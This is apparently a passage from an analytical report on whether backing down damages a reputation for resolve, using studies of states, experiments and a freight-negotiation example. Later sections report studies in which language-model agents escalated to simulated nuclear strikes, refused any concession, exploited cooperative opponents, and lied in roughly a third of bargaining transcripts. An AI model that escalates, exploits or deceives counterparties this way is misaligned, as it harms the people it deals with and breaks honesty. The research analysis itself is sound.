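These cases are good evidence that leaders can carry a lesson from one crisis to another, but weaker evidence of how often they do. Harvey and Mitton selected three crises that resembled the later one over Syria, and in each an opponent had doubted an American threat. Their account would therefore leave out a government that studied the same record and decided not to challenge the United States. Harvey and Mitton also accept that Milosevic probably had other reasons to resist, such as Kosovo's symbolic importance and pressure at home.

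### Survey experiments on countries and leaders

In a survey experiment, the researcher decides at random which country has backed down, so the retreat cannot result from hidden weakness. *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics* (Renshon, Dafoe and Huth) reports two such experiments with Americans recruited online.

In the first experiment, in August 2014, 1,804 participants read about a territorial dispute between Country A and Country B, then estimated how likely Country A was to back down. The researchers varied four facts at random: whether A had stood firm or backed down in earlier disputes with B, whether it still had the same leader, whether that leader had "complete" or "very little" control of foreign policy, and whether A was stronger than B, weaker or about equal. Participants could earn a bonus by remembering the details, and 82% got all four right.

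The second experiment, in February 2015, used a detailed story about the United States and Iran, based on a war game at the Brookings Institution. In the scenario, Iran had walked out of nuclear talks, terrorists it backed had killed Americans, and the United States had blockaded the Strait of Hormuz. Participants estimated whether Iran would back down.

| Scenario | Estimated chance of standing firm, after past retreats | The same, after past firmness | Extra effect of the record if the same leader remains and has little influence | The same, if the leader has great influence |
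|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries A and B | 35% | 80% | 16 points | 24 points |
| United States and Iran | 32% | 66% | 5 points | 11 points |

The record made a large difference in both scenarios. In the first, this was true whether A was stronger than B, weaker or equal, so participants still considered the past when they knew the balance of power. This is hard to reconcile with the strictest reading of Press's theory, though Press was writing about national leaders, not members of the public.

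The record also mattered more when the same leader was still in office, especially a powerful one. In the first scenario, when the leader had complete control of foreign policy, the effect of the record was 51 points if the leader stayed and 28 if a new one took over. This drop supports the earlier conjecture that a reputation attaches to whoever has the most influence over the behaviour, although more than half of the effect remained. If suppliers reason like these participants, the retailer could avoid part of the damage from a concession by replacing its agent's model.

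Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found no such difference between leaders who stayed and leaders who left. This may be because real successors often resemble the people they replace. Renshon and colleagues point out that when successive leaders have nearly the same preferences, observers should attach the reputation to the country.

The size of these effects is a poor guide to real disputes. Participants read the relevant history in a short summary, whereas an official has to pick it out from a great deal of other information. Participants also risked nothing on their estimates. Renshon and colleagues argue that experienced officials would probably draw such inferences more consistently than the public, but say that officials might rely on their greater knowledge instead.

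The design also compares countries that had retreated only with countries that had stood firm, not with countries that had no record. The 45-point difference in the first scenario could therefore come mostly from the harm done by retreating or mostly from the benefit of standing firm. If participants would have given a country with no record a 75% chance of standing firm, retreating lowered that estimate by 40 points, but if they would have said 40%, it lowered the estimate by only 5. Testing Mercer's claim that adversaries learn from firmness but not from retreat would require a group of countries with no record.

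### Laboratory games with money at stake

Laboratory games make participants act on what they believe. In *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, Tingley and Walter (2011) had people at Princeton play a version of the chain-store game. A defender met either four or eight challengers in turn, and each challenger could see how the defender had treated the earlier ones. The challengers knew that a third of defenders were "committed", meaning they earned more by fighting than by giving way. An uncommitted defender earned 160 for giving way and 70 for fighting.

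In a laboratory game, seeing a defender back down made people significantly more likely to challenge it. The challengers knew nothing else about the defender, so this is the clearest evidence that people use a record of retreat against the person who retreated. But the setting was artificial, because the experimenters assigned each defender a fixed type, which guaranteed that past behaviour was a useful guide. The game therefore shows that people use a record when it is informative, but not how informative records usually are outside the laboratory.

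The defenders followed the theory less closely. People facing four challengers fought the early ones as readily as people facing eight, although in theory an uncommitted defender with only four should give way earlier because there are fewer later challengers to deter. Defenders also fought early challengers less than the theory predicts and late ones more. They fought more for their reputations as they gained experience, although some kept playing badly. Tingley and Walter suggest that those players either cared less about money or had trouble working out the game.

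Real people do make early concessions, although these never happen in Kreps and Wilson's solution. A purchasing agent's counterparties may be equally inconsistent. If so, a payment early in a series could be a sign of poor reasoning as well as low resolve.

The game and its payoffs come from *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing* (Jung, Kagel and Levin, 1994), whose version had eight challengers. "Weak" defenders, who would earn more in any one round by giving way, often fought all the early challengers. They did so even in sessions where the experimenters had included no "strong" defenders, whose best choice is always to fight. By Selten's reasoning, nobody should have fought in those sessions.

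One explanation is that players supplied the doubt themselves. Most people have met someone who will fight at a loss out of spite or pride, so a challenger may suspect this of a stranger without an experimenter suggesting it. That would help explain where the small initial doubt comes from, which Kreps and Wilson left open. Their model still did poorly in detail, and Jung and colleagues rejected several of its predictions.

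Other laboratory studies of price wars have had mixed results on whether defenders fight at all. Bruttel and Glöckner (2017) describe one that found no predatory pricing even in very favourable conditions and another, by Glenn Harrison, that did find it. A later team could not reproduce Harrison's result with his design but did so with a simpler one. In a classroom version, defenders only sometimes ended up with a monopoly. People may fight for a reputation mainly when the game is simple enough for them to see the benefit. This would limit what we can infer from the experiments about governments, which rarely face a dispute as simple as "fight or give way".

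### Statements, excuses and the withdrawal from Afghanistan

In most of these studies the actor says nothing, but Danielle Lupton's *Reputation for Resolve* (2020) examines how a leader's words and actions work together. Lupton used two sets of survey experiments and two historical case studies of how Khrushchev judged Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy (Debs, Blankenship and colleagues 2023, *Roundtable Review 14-12*). She argues that firm statements early in a leader's time in office make others think the leader is more resolute, especially when they have seen little of the leader's behaviour, but that backing down afterwards undoes the benefit. She also argues that a reputation is hard to change once it has formed.

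In Lupton's second set of experiments, a new leader's own conduct strongly affected how participants judged that leader, regardless of what the predecessor had done. This result gives more weight to the individual leader than Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's statistics do, although Lupton also finds that the country's existing reputation affects how others see its leader. One reviewer, Brian Blankenship, objected that a leader's words are difficult to separate from their context, because the same statement can mean different things in different circumstances. A historian reading Khrushchev's assessments of Kennedy cannot hold the context fixed, as an experimenter can.

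Lupton's findings suggest that a firm opening message to a new supplier may help the purchasing agent, but only until the agent pays. They don't show whether the supplier would then see the agent as weak or dishonest.

An agent that has backed down can also offer an excuse, such as telling the supplier that it paid only because no other haulier had trucks in August. Renshon and colleagues did not vary the reason for a retreat, so their surveys cannot show how much an excuse would help. In theory, it should help only if the supplier can check it, since an agent with plenty of alternatives could make the same claim.

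Even a true excuse might not help. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, drawing on the political scientist Gregory Miller, note that observers who blame a retreat on circumstances may expect the same circumstances to recur. A supplier that believes the retailer's excuse about trucks has reason to add its next surcharge in August, when the same problem may return. An excuse would protect the retailer better if it concerned something unlikely to happen again, such as a fire at a rival haulier's depot.

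The American withdrawal from Afghanistan in 2021 restarted the public argument about reputation. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Republican leaders put part of the blame on the withdrawal, saying it had created a "perception of weakness". Russia had already seized Crimea in 2014, so its demands on Ukraine predated the withdrawal, although the timing of the invasion fits their claim. Showing that the withdrawal made the difference would require evidence that it led Russian leaders to lower their estimate of American or allied resolve, and that they would otherwise have held back.

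Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's figures are a poor guide to the case of the United States in Afghanistan. Their data stop in 2001, and their main measure covers only countries that yielded without using force, whereas the United States had fought for twenty years. An observer could conclude from the war that the United States eventually gives up, or that it will bear losses for two decades over a country of limited importance to it. When they widened their measure to include countries that had fought and lost, the effect on later challenges was sometimes weaker.

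Lupton's theory could support opposite expectations here. President Biden was in his first year in office, when his conduct should have mattered most. But he had also spent decades in Congress, and Debs and colleagues ask whether a leader with such a long public record has less of a reputation left to form.

### Which similarities carry an inference

In *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler credit recent books with moving the field towards agreement that reputation matters, and with clarifying when observers are most likely to rely on it. Much of the evidence on when they do so concerns how closely one dispute resembles another.

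One such resemblance is between the observer and the other party in the earlier dispute. George Downs and Michael Jones, as described by Harvey and Mitton, argue that a NATO failure in Kosovo or Macedonia would not have seriously damaged NATO's credibility in Western Europe. Only small states that thought NATO valued them no more than the places it had abandoned would have had reason to worry. Mark Crescenzi similarly argues that a state learns more from how another state treats a third party when the observing state resembles that third party. A small haulier that reads about the retailer paying a surcharge to its largest haulier may therefore conclude that the largest haulier has bargaining power, not that the retailer is an easy target.

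Reputation also depends on region and subject matter. One of Huth's literature reviews found more evidence of reputations between the same two states, or within one region, than worldwide. An earlier review by Huth found only weak support for the idea that all commitments depend on one another. This fits Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's results on territory and counts against the broadest version of Schelling's argument.

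People can draw inferences from one dispute about how someone will act in another, even when the two look quite different. In August 1981 President Reagan fired 11,345 striking air traffic controllers. The strike had nothing to do with foreign policy, but an aide to the Speaker of the House reported that Soviet officials were impressed. *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation* (Goldfien, Joseph and McManus, 2023) uses the case to introduce a more exact account of what makes disputes similar.

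In their account, an observer learns more from a domestic decision if standing firm has consequences similar to those of war, such as deaths or a risk to the leader's position. A leader who accepts such consequences at home will probably accept them abroad too. The observer also learns more if the decision is important to the leader. When the stakes are small, a leader may stand firm just to impress future opponents, so the observer learns little from it. A leader whose survival is at stake is too occupied with surviving to think about impressing anyone. A very important decision can therefore reveal as much as an international crisis, even when its consequences are less like those of war.

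Goldfien and colleagues tested this in June 2021 with 1,878 Americans, who each judged five versions of the leader of an invented country called Arcadia. The versions varied at random in how the leader had come to power, responded to protests, negotiated over health care, handled an invitation to speak at a university caught up in a scandal, and behaved in an earlier international crisis. Participants rated how likely the leader was to send the navy into a disputed sea if the United States imposed a blockade.

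Using force against protesters raised those ratings by as much as having fought in the earlier crisis. Taking power in a coup and refusing to compromise on health care also raised them, and the three domestic choices together had a larger effect than behavior in the crisis. In a supplementary experiment, no single domestic choice had as large an effect as behavior in the crisis, although repressing protests still had a large one. Like Renshon and colleagues' surveys, these experiments compared only standing firm with backing down, so they don't isolate the damage done by backing down.

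This account changes which of the retailer's disputes a haulier should study. Suppose the retailer recently endured a six-week strike at its own warehouse rather than meet a wage demand. The strike had nothing to do with freight, but it caused late deliveries and lost sales, which the retailer would also suffer if it changed hauliers. Holding out was also too expensive to have been done just to impress hauliers. A haulier might reasonably learn more from the strike than from a $50 parking charge that the retailer's agent paid without comment, even though that charge came from another haulier.

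Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler think recent research does not yet fully explain how observers draw these inferences, partly because it has given too little attention to the observers' psychology. Observers and the party they are judging may disagree about which cases are alike. Argentina's leaders classed the Falklands with the colonies that Britain had given up, but the British government treated the islands differently and fought for them. Similarly, the retailer may regard a fuel surcharge and a claim for damaged goods as unrelated, but a haulier that sees them as alike will expect the retailer to pay both.

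## How language-model agents respond to restraint and firmness

The evidence so far comes from governments and human volunteers, but the supplier in a freight dispute may also use an agent that runs on a language model. Such a model has learned from text that includes decades of argument about deterrence, and it can read a long log in seconds. The most detailed study of how these models treat an opponent's past conduct uses a simulated nuclear crisis. The setting is very different from freight, but the players repeatedly make threats and then decide whether to carry them out.

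### A nuclear crisis between language models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in all.

On every turn, both leaders announced an intention, called a signal, and chose an action that could differ from it. They moved simultaneously. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Each action had a hidden score, such as 80 for a full-scale conventional assault, 450 for a limited nuclear strike, and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The side with the higher-scoring action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two scores, and a large enough lead won the game.

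Before choosing, each model saw a panel of its opponent's signals and actions over the last five turns, then had to rate the opponent's credibility and forecast its next move. Nuclear actions that went far beyond the opponent's signal stayed on the panel for longer, but empty threats dropped off after five turns. The simulation therefore can't show how long the damage from backing down lasts.

Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, and no model chose one, even when it was losing. The mildest action any of them took, sending its forces back to their starting positions, made up about 7% of choices. One copy of Claude reasoned that if it backed down, "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve". Payne suggests that training may have made capitulation harder for the models than escalation, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

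The instructions are a simpler explanation. Claude wrote that sentence in a scenario where one of the two leaders was told that backing down would set off challenges around the world. In another scenario, both leaders were told that allies would defect if they looked weak. Every game without a deadline used a scenario of one of these two kinds. Conceding also lost territory under the scoring rule and earned nothing in return. The refusal to concede is therefore weak evidence that the models would apply Schelling's view to a dispute without being prompted. But some of the reluctance may not depend on such instructions. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier 14-day simulation with eight nation agents in which no model de-escalated. That simulation could start from neutral conditions.

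### What opponents made of GPT-5.2's restraint

Nine games had no deadline beyond a 40-turn limit, and twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the two groups.

| Model | Wins against other models, no deadline | Wins, deadline | Average action, no deadline | Average action, deadline | Rated "highly credible" on resolve, no deadline | The same, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
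| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 | 46% | 47% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 | 43% | 67% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 | 31% | 23% |

Payne concludes that GPT-5.2 lost the open-ended games because opponents trusted it to hold back. His "credibility" is mostly a reputation for honesty, since the models rated whether an opponent did what it said. On his account, opponents believed GPT-5.2 and exploited it. In Sartori's later model, anyone who concedes honestly while their resolve stays low faces the same danger.

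The table only partly supports him. In the open-ended games, opponents rated GPT-5.2 highly credible slightly less often than they rated Claude, which won all of its games. GPT-5.2's actions were notably milder than the other models', but they still averaged close to a full-scale conventional assault.

The scoring rule also makes the losses hard to interpret. If one side launches a conventional assault and the other launches a limited nuclear strike, the second side gains territory regardless of what either remembers. So GPT-5.2 could have lost all four games even if its opponents had no access to its record.

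Better evidence comes from what the models wrote before they acted. In one game, GPT-5.2 dropped from a nuclear threat to nuclear signalling on turn 10. Three turns later, Claude cited that retreat as proof that GPT-5.2 lacked "true resolve", pressed on and won. This is about as close as the simulation comes to showing the effect of a single concession. Although Claude welcomed the retreat, it attributed it largely to GPT-5.2's character, contrary to Mercer's theory. But Claude also mentioned the other side's young and inexperienced leaders, a description that came from its briefing.

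The simulation showed the models the record and prompted them every turn to assess whether the opponent followed through on its threats, so they did not have to think of checking the record themselves. A supplier's agent without such an instruction might never open the log.

Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation but exceeded them 70% of the time at middling levels. The opposing models could observe this pattern but did not adapt to it. They seem to have been better at forming a general impression of an opponent than at learning when that impression stopped applying.

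GPT-5.2's threats test more directly whether backing down damages credibility. It made 241 conditional threats ("if you do this, we will do that") and often failed to act on them. Claude made 34 and kept its actions closer to its words. Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of GPT-5.2's threats and 29% of Claude's. If GPT-5.2's empty threats had ruined the credibility of its later ones, the gap should have been much larger.

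This supports the sceptics, but only weakly. Claude's figure represents about ten successes, and if the threats were independent, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 46%. GPT-5.2's behaviour also differed considerably between the games in which it made its threats.

### Firmness and deadlines

Being tough did not reliably make opponents retreat either. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions, a category that starts with announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration. Opponents de-escalated on the next turn 25% of the time. After actual nuclear strikes, they did so 18% of the time according to his main text, or 4 times in 28 (14%) according to his appendix.

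These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how often opponents de-escalated after conventional actions. A 25% rate would be impressive if the conventional rate were 10%, but a conventional rate of 40% would mean that nuclear threats made matters worse. The scoring rule also penalized de-escalation. A leader who de-escalated received nothing in return, whereas the supplier in the freight case at least keeps the retailer's business when it drops its surcharge.

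High mutual credibility did not always prevent escalation. Two copies of Claude that rated each other highly credible reached nuclear action on turn 4, and their game was over by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 rated each other just as highly but played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Believing an opponent helps prevent escalation only if the opponent is expected to show restraint. Each pair played only one game, and the scenarios differed, so even the difference between the models is uncertain.

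In the deadline games, an opponent's record could be misleading. In one game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12. It noted that GPT-5.2 had recently failed to carry out a nuclear threat and thought GPT-5.2's resolve might be "cracking". Claude expected a demonstration blast at most, but GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy Claude's cities, which was enough to win the game outright under the scoring rule.

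Gemini made a similar mistake twice. In one of those games, GPT-5.2 had held back for 18 turns. Gemini cited the gap between GPT-5.2's words and actions and forecast a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign.

On the last turn, restraint meant certain defeat, so GPT-5.2's incentives had changed even though its record had not. An opponent that reasoned as Press describes would have considered what GPT-5.2 stood to lose on that turn and paid less attention to the previous eighteen. These games suggest that models rely on the record, unlike the leaders Press describes, and that they would sometimes do better to follow his advice. A haulier could make the same error if it watched the retailer pay surcharges all year and then added one the week before the retailer chose next year's carriers.

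### How much the simulation can show

GPT-5.2 won six of its twelve games against other models, and all six wins came in the eight games with deadlines. If the wins had fallen at random among the twelve games, this would happen about 3% of the time, so the pattern is probably real. But Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios that contained them. Leaders with a deadline also read that they faced a first strike, the overthrow of their government or the loss of a vital territory or resource.

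Chance also played a large part. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident that raised them by one to three steps, and accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. Both times GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war, it had chosen a less extreme action that an accident then escalated. Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. For example, a table lists eight comeback victories, while the text mentions twelve.

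The models are no longer current, and a newer one may respond differently to the same opponent. More important for a purchasing agent, every game began with no history and involved the same two players throughout. The simulation is therefore informative about a supplier that presses harder during a dispute because the retailer has just given ground, but it doesn't cover a second supplier that reads about the dispute months later and has to decide whether it is relevant to its own dealings with the retailer.

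### Games in which researchers control the history

*SODE* (2026) varies the opponent's record and compares how often language-model agents cooperate. The agents are paired with strangers who have a high, medium or low public score and a short visible history. In some additional rounds, the agents have no information about the stranger.

Like most experiments of this kind, it measures cooperation rather than backing down. Others may have good reason to treat a cooperative player well, but a retailer with a record of paying surcharges may just attract more of them. Results from these games apply to the freight case only when they show how a model treats someone it predicts will give in.

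*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games in which everyone gains from cooperation but each player is tempted to cheat. In one arrangement, players met a new partner each round and could see how that partner had behaved before. The models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. This could be the kind of exploitation Schelling feared, or it may be an effect of timing, because partners without a history probably appeared mainly at the start, when a player has the most to gain from making a good impression.

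Tewolde and colleagues also found that contracts and neutral mediators produced more cooperation than reputation did. This finding supports the view that agents can often get what they want without building a reputation.

Results from other studies differ on whether models exploit soft opponents. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma that produced nearly 32,000 decisions. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those that cheated, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this badly hurt their results. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), models often settled into mutual cooperation with highly cooperative strategies. A retailer therefore can't predict how a supplier's agent will treat a concession without knowing which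 model the agent uses, and perhaps which version.

Limited evidence also suggests that a single act may matter little. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) reports that Fontana and colleagues found that Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 changed their behaviour sharply when an opponent's rate of cheating crossed about 30%. A model with such a threshold would ignore one instance of cheating in ten rounds but might react strongly to one in the first two. If suppliers' agents treated payments in the same way, a concession would do most damage to a purchasing agent with a short record. But nobody has shown that they do, and both models are very old.

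*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) varied the setting but not the players' track records. Four models played 320 games in which each side could attack or do nothing, and the first attack ended the game.

| Setting | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
| Three players, unknown number of rounds | 81.3% |
| Two players, ten rounds announced in advance | 100% |
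| Two players who could exchange messages, unknown number of rounds | 42.5% |

In the basic version, nearly all attacks came in the first round, before either side had a record to judge. When ten rounds were announced, the result resembled Selten's argument, and the models explicitly reasoned backwards from the last round. They did not follow his theory fully, since they kept the peace for an average of 1.7 rounds before one side attacked. Together with GPT-5.2's behaviour under deadlines, this suggests that restraint is least dependable when an agent knows the relationship is about to end.

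The messages were cheap talk, but they prevented many attacks, as one would expect from Sartori's view. However, an attack ended the game, so players never had to deal again with someone who had broken a promise, and they could not back down and then face another demand.

### From reading an opponent to asking for more

A supplier's agent might conclude that the retailer gives in easily and still fail to get a better deal. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave negotiating agents information about what the other side wanted. The agents described those preferences accurately and early in their reasoning, but did not reliably get better deals. They often responded to what the other side valued without getting anything they valued in return. The opening offers largely determined the outcomes.

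This matters for the last of the four steps from a concession to damage, because current agents may be better at reading a record than at exploiting it. It also suggests a simple way a record could do harm. If opening offers matter so much, a supplier's agent that reads about a $2,000 payment could do harm just by using that figure as a reference point and opening at $2,500, without any clever planning.

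*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) reports that trusting the right parties did not guarantee an agreement in repeated negotiations among several agents.

The largest set of negotiations is better evidence about honesty than about resolve. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) collected over 25,000 transcripts of agents bargaining over jobs, licences and prices. By its measure, Gemini 3 Pro lied in about 40% of cases, GPT-5.2 in about 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in about 32%, while the rates for xAI's models were in the single digits or low double digits. These differences are large enough that knowing which model an agent runs on would help a counterparty decide how far to believe it. But the negotiations were separate and lasted at most six rounds, so the benchmark did not test what happens when a counterparty can read about an agent's previous deal.

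### Character or circumstances

Whether a payment damages the retailer also depends on how the supplier's agent explains it. Several studies suggest that language models, like humans, tend to explain other people's conduct by their character. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (2026) describes agents that blamed their own failures on the situation and other agents' failures on flaws in those agents. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes a test for this tendency, in which a model rates the same explanations for a controversial action both as the person who did it and as an onlooker.

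Larger models may be more likely to explain outcomes by a person's character. *Talent or Luck?* (2025) compared how three Llama models, with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters, explained people's successes and failures. The smaller two more often cited luck or the difficulty of the task, while the largest more often cited something about the person. The three models came from different releases, so size may not be the only cause.

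Payne's accidents provide another test, because only the affected side knew an escalation was unintended. No model told its opponent about an accident, and opponents treated accidents as deliberate. Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, but it may have been a reasonable guess. Suppose a player deliberately exceeds its signal on 30% of its nuclear-level turns and has an accident on 10%. About 27% of the surprises then involve an accident, so an opponent that assumes intent is usually right but should not be certain.

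Models can take circumstances into account when a story spells them out. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models 7,639 questions about who was responsible or to blame for a bad outcome. The stories varied whether a person had acted freely, known what would happen and been able to prevent it. The models only partly agreed with human judges, and larger models agreed more. In some models, the researchers also found internal activity that represented these factors. Strengthening or weakening it shifted the models' judgments in the direction that theories of human attribution predict.

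However, whether an agent blames another for its behavior is separate from what it expects the other to do next. A supplier's agent can accept the retailer's excuse about August and still plan another surcharge for the following August. To test Mercer's theory on language models, researchers would have to show the same retreat to an agent that gained from it and to one that lost, then ask both what they expected next time.

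### The missing experiment on a single concession

No published study appears to isolate the effect of one concession on a language model's later demands, and none seems to have had language models play the chain-store game that Tingley and Walter used with people. The existing experiments vary the general tone of a record, the rules of the game or the opponent's strategy, so a concession is at most one part of what changes.

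The experiment would be cheap to run. Each supplier's agent would see one of four logs before facing the same freight dispute: an empty log, one in which the retailer refused a surcharge, one in which it paid without comment, or one in which it threatened to leave and then paid. Comparing each of the other logs with the empty one would separate the harm of yielding from the benefit of standing firm, which the survey experiments on countries could not do. Comparing the last two would show whether the harm came from the broken threat or from the payment. The experimenters could also tell half the agents that leaving would cost the retailer $5,000. If the log no longer affected how those agents behaved, the result would strongly support Press's argument.

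Suppose agents with an empty log add a surcharge 30% of the time and agents that have read about a payment do so 40% of the time. A study would need roughly 350 negotiations per log to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% threshold, or about 2,800 for all eight versions of the log. Zhu and colleagues have already collected many times that number of transcripts.

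## Whether an AI agent's record follows it

The retailer's log can help a haulier predict what will happen if it adds its own surcharge, but only if whatever caused the earlier payment is still in place. A state's reputation may attach to its leader or to the country, but a software agent's could attach to at least six things.

An AI agent's record could attach to several things. The smallest is the session, a single conversation with its own memory. The account is the name or digital wallet that counterparties see. The deployed agent is a model combined with its instructions, tools and settings. The record could also attach to the underlying model, the developer that trained it, or the principal, here the retailer.

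A payment can be evidence about any of the six, depending on why the agent paid. A payment made under the retailer's own rule is evidence about the retailer, and one made because the model is accommodating is evidence about every company that uses the model. But if the haulier's agent happened to find an argument that worked, the payment is evidence about little more than that session. A haulier can't tell which reason applied from a log that shows only the payment, so it has to consider what has changed since.

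### The freight agent after four changes

If the retailer changes only the agent's name, everything that led to the payment stays the same, so the old record is still as good a guide to the agent's behaviour, provided a haulier can find it. Hauliers usually can, because the loads still leave the same warehouse and the same company still pays the bills. A new name hides an agent only if its principal is hidden too, as may happen when agents buy data or computing power from strangers online.

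A new prompt is harder to judge, because outsiders rarely see it and a small change can have a large effect. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* measured the effect by rerunning a simplified form of the eight-nation simulation it describes, with one small model, Mistral-7B, playing every nation. Each action had an escalation score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. The researchers added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. In separate runs, they left the prompt unchanged and lowered the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is.

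| What the researchers changed | Average escalation score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.37 |
| Added a summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 |
| Asked the model to balance its goals against the risk of provoking others | 4.61 |
| Asked the model to think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 |
| Halved the temperature | 3.96 |
| Cut the temperature almost to zero | 3.33 |

Someone who had watched the model only under the original prompt would have expected more than twice the escalation it showed when asked to think about de-escalating. The temperature results pose another problem for a haulier, which could read the agent's entire prompt and still miss a change in that setting. Some conduct did carry over, since every version escalated to some extent.

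Even when nothing changed, scores ranged from about 1 to 12 across simulations, so one score was a poor predictor of the next. The study ran each version only ten times, on one small model, and the most effective prompt asked directly for the conduct the researchers wanted. The study therefore shows that a new prompt can make an agent's record obsolete when the prompt addresses the recorded conduct. A new prompt about the format of invoices might leave the agent just as willing to pay surcharges.

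A model update doesn't change the retailer's situation. A supplier that inferred from the payment that moving the orders would cost $5,000 can still rely on that inference, since the cost doesn't depend on which model does the bargaining. The supplier can rely less on what it learned about the old model's habits, such as how soon it gave way or how often it bluffed. Some habits may survive if the developer trains each version similarly, but an outsider would have to test the new model to find out which.

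Running a thousand copies of an agent makes its settings easy to learn. Suppose a haulier thinks the agent pays either 10% of the time or 90% of the time, and considers both equally likely. One payment by any copy raises the probability of the higher rate to 90%. A payment by a second copy raises it to nearly 99%, so the other 998 logs add little.

A large number of copies also makes accidental payments almost certain. If the retailer has told every copy never to pay, but each pays by mistake in 1% of disputes, a thousand disputes will produce about ten payments. The chance of no payments is about one in 23,000, so the retailer can't pass for a commitment type. The harm depends on how hauliers use the logs. A haulier that counts all thousand disputes will see that the agent stood firm about 99% of the time, while a haulier that searches only for payments will see about ten concessions.

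### A public registry for agents

To use a record at all, a haulier has to connect it with the agent it is dealing with. ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries that let any agent have a lasting identifier. The registries run on blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers maintain jointly so that no single company controls the entries. The standard has been live on Ethereum, a large blockchain, since 29 January 2026. It has three parts:

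- The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a digital token. The token points to a file that describes the agent and lists its services.
- The Reputation Registry lets other parties post feedback about the agent.
- The Validation Registry is meant to store the results of independent checks on the agent's work.

Under the Ethereum standard, the token's owner can edit the file or transfer the token, so the same identifier can later refer to a different agent. A retailer could put a different model behind the token without leaving any trace in the registry. It could also sell the token, which would give a timid buyer the reputation that a tougher agent had earned. Hauliers could at least see the sale, because the ledger records transfers.

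*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) distinguishes protocol identity from economic identity and points out that ERC-8004 provides only the first. ERC-8004 identifies a token, but not necessarily a person or company that would bear the consequences of misconduct.

The validation part could help show whether an agent has changed, since special hardware could certify that the agent still runs the same software. But according to QuickNode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026), last updated in April, that part was running only on test networks while a working group finished the certification process.

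### What the registries contain

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the first empirical study of the standard across several blockchains. Its dataset contains every identity and feedback entry on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
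| Feedback entries | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Entries with no proof of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers who appear to be coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left once those reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Roughly 12,000 of the 173,473 registrations therefore belonged to agents whose files declared a service. Xiong and colleagues call these services live in their summary, but their detailed count is of declared services. Many of the other registrations were placeholders, and on Ethereum more than half had no file at all.

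The feedback was worse, and Xiong and colleagues conclude that it cannot serve as a trust signal. The scores measure different things on different scales, a single entry can move an average by any amount, almost no entries include evidence of a real transaction, and faking a score costs almost nothing. One agent averaged 99.9 out of 100 across 1,552 ratings, but one more rating could have brought that average down to zero because the registry accepts enormous negative numbers. Even if the registry had capped scores at 100, a single top rating would have lifted the typical agent above 90, at a cost of about a quarter of a cent on Base and 5.5 cents on Ethereum.

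The figures for coordinated reviewers are less certain because they rest on tracing the first funds in reviewers' wallets to a shared source. A company that sets up wallets for many honest customers could produce the same pattern. In the largest groups, though, the reviewers also gave similar scores with identical labels to one agent after another, which looks automated. The other three objections would stand even if every reviewer were honest.

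A more basic problem for the freight case is that the feedback labels cover aspects of an agent's service, such as response time, reachability, quality and contract risk, rather than its firmness in a dispute. A buyer that pays every surcharge on time might well earn excellent marks from its hauliers.

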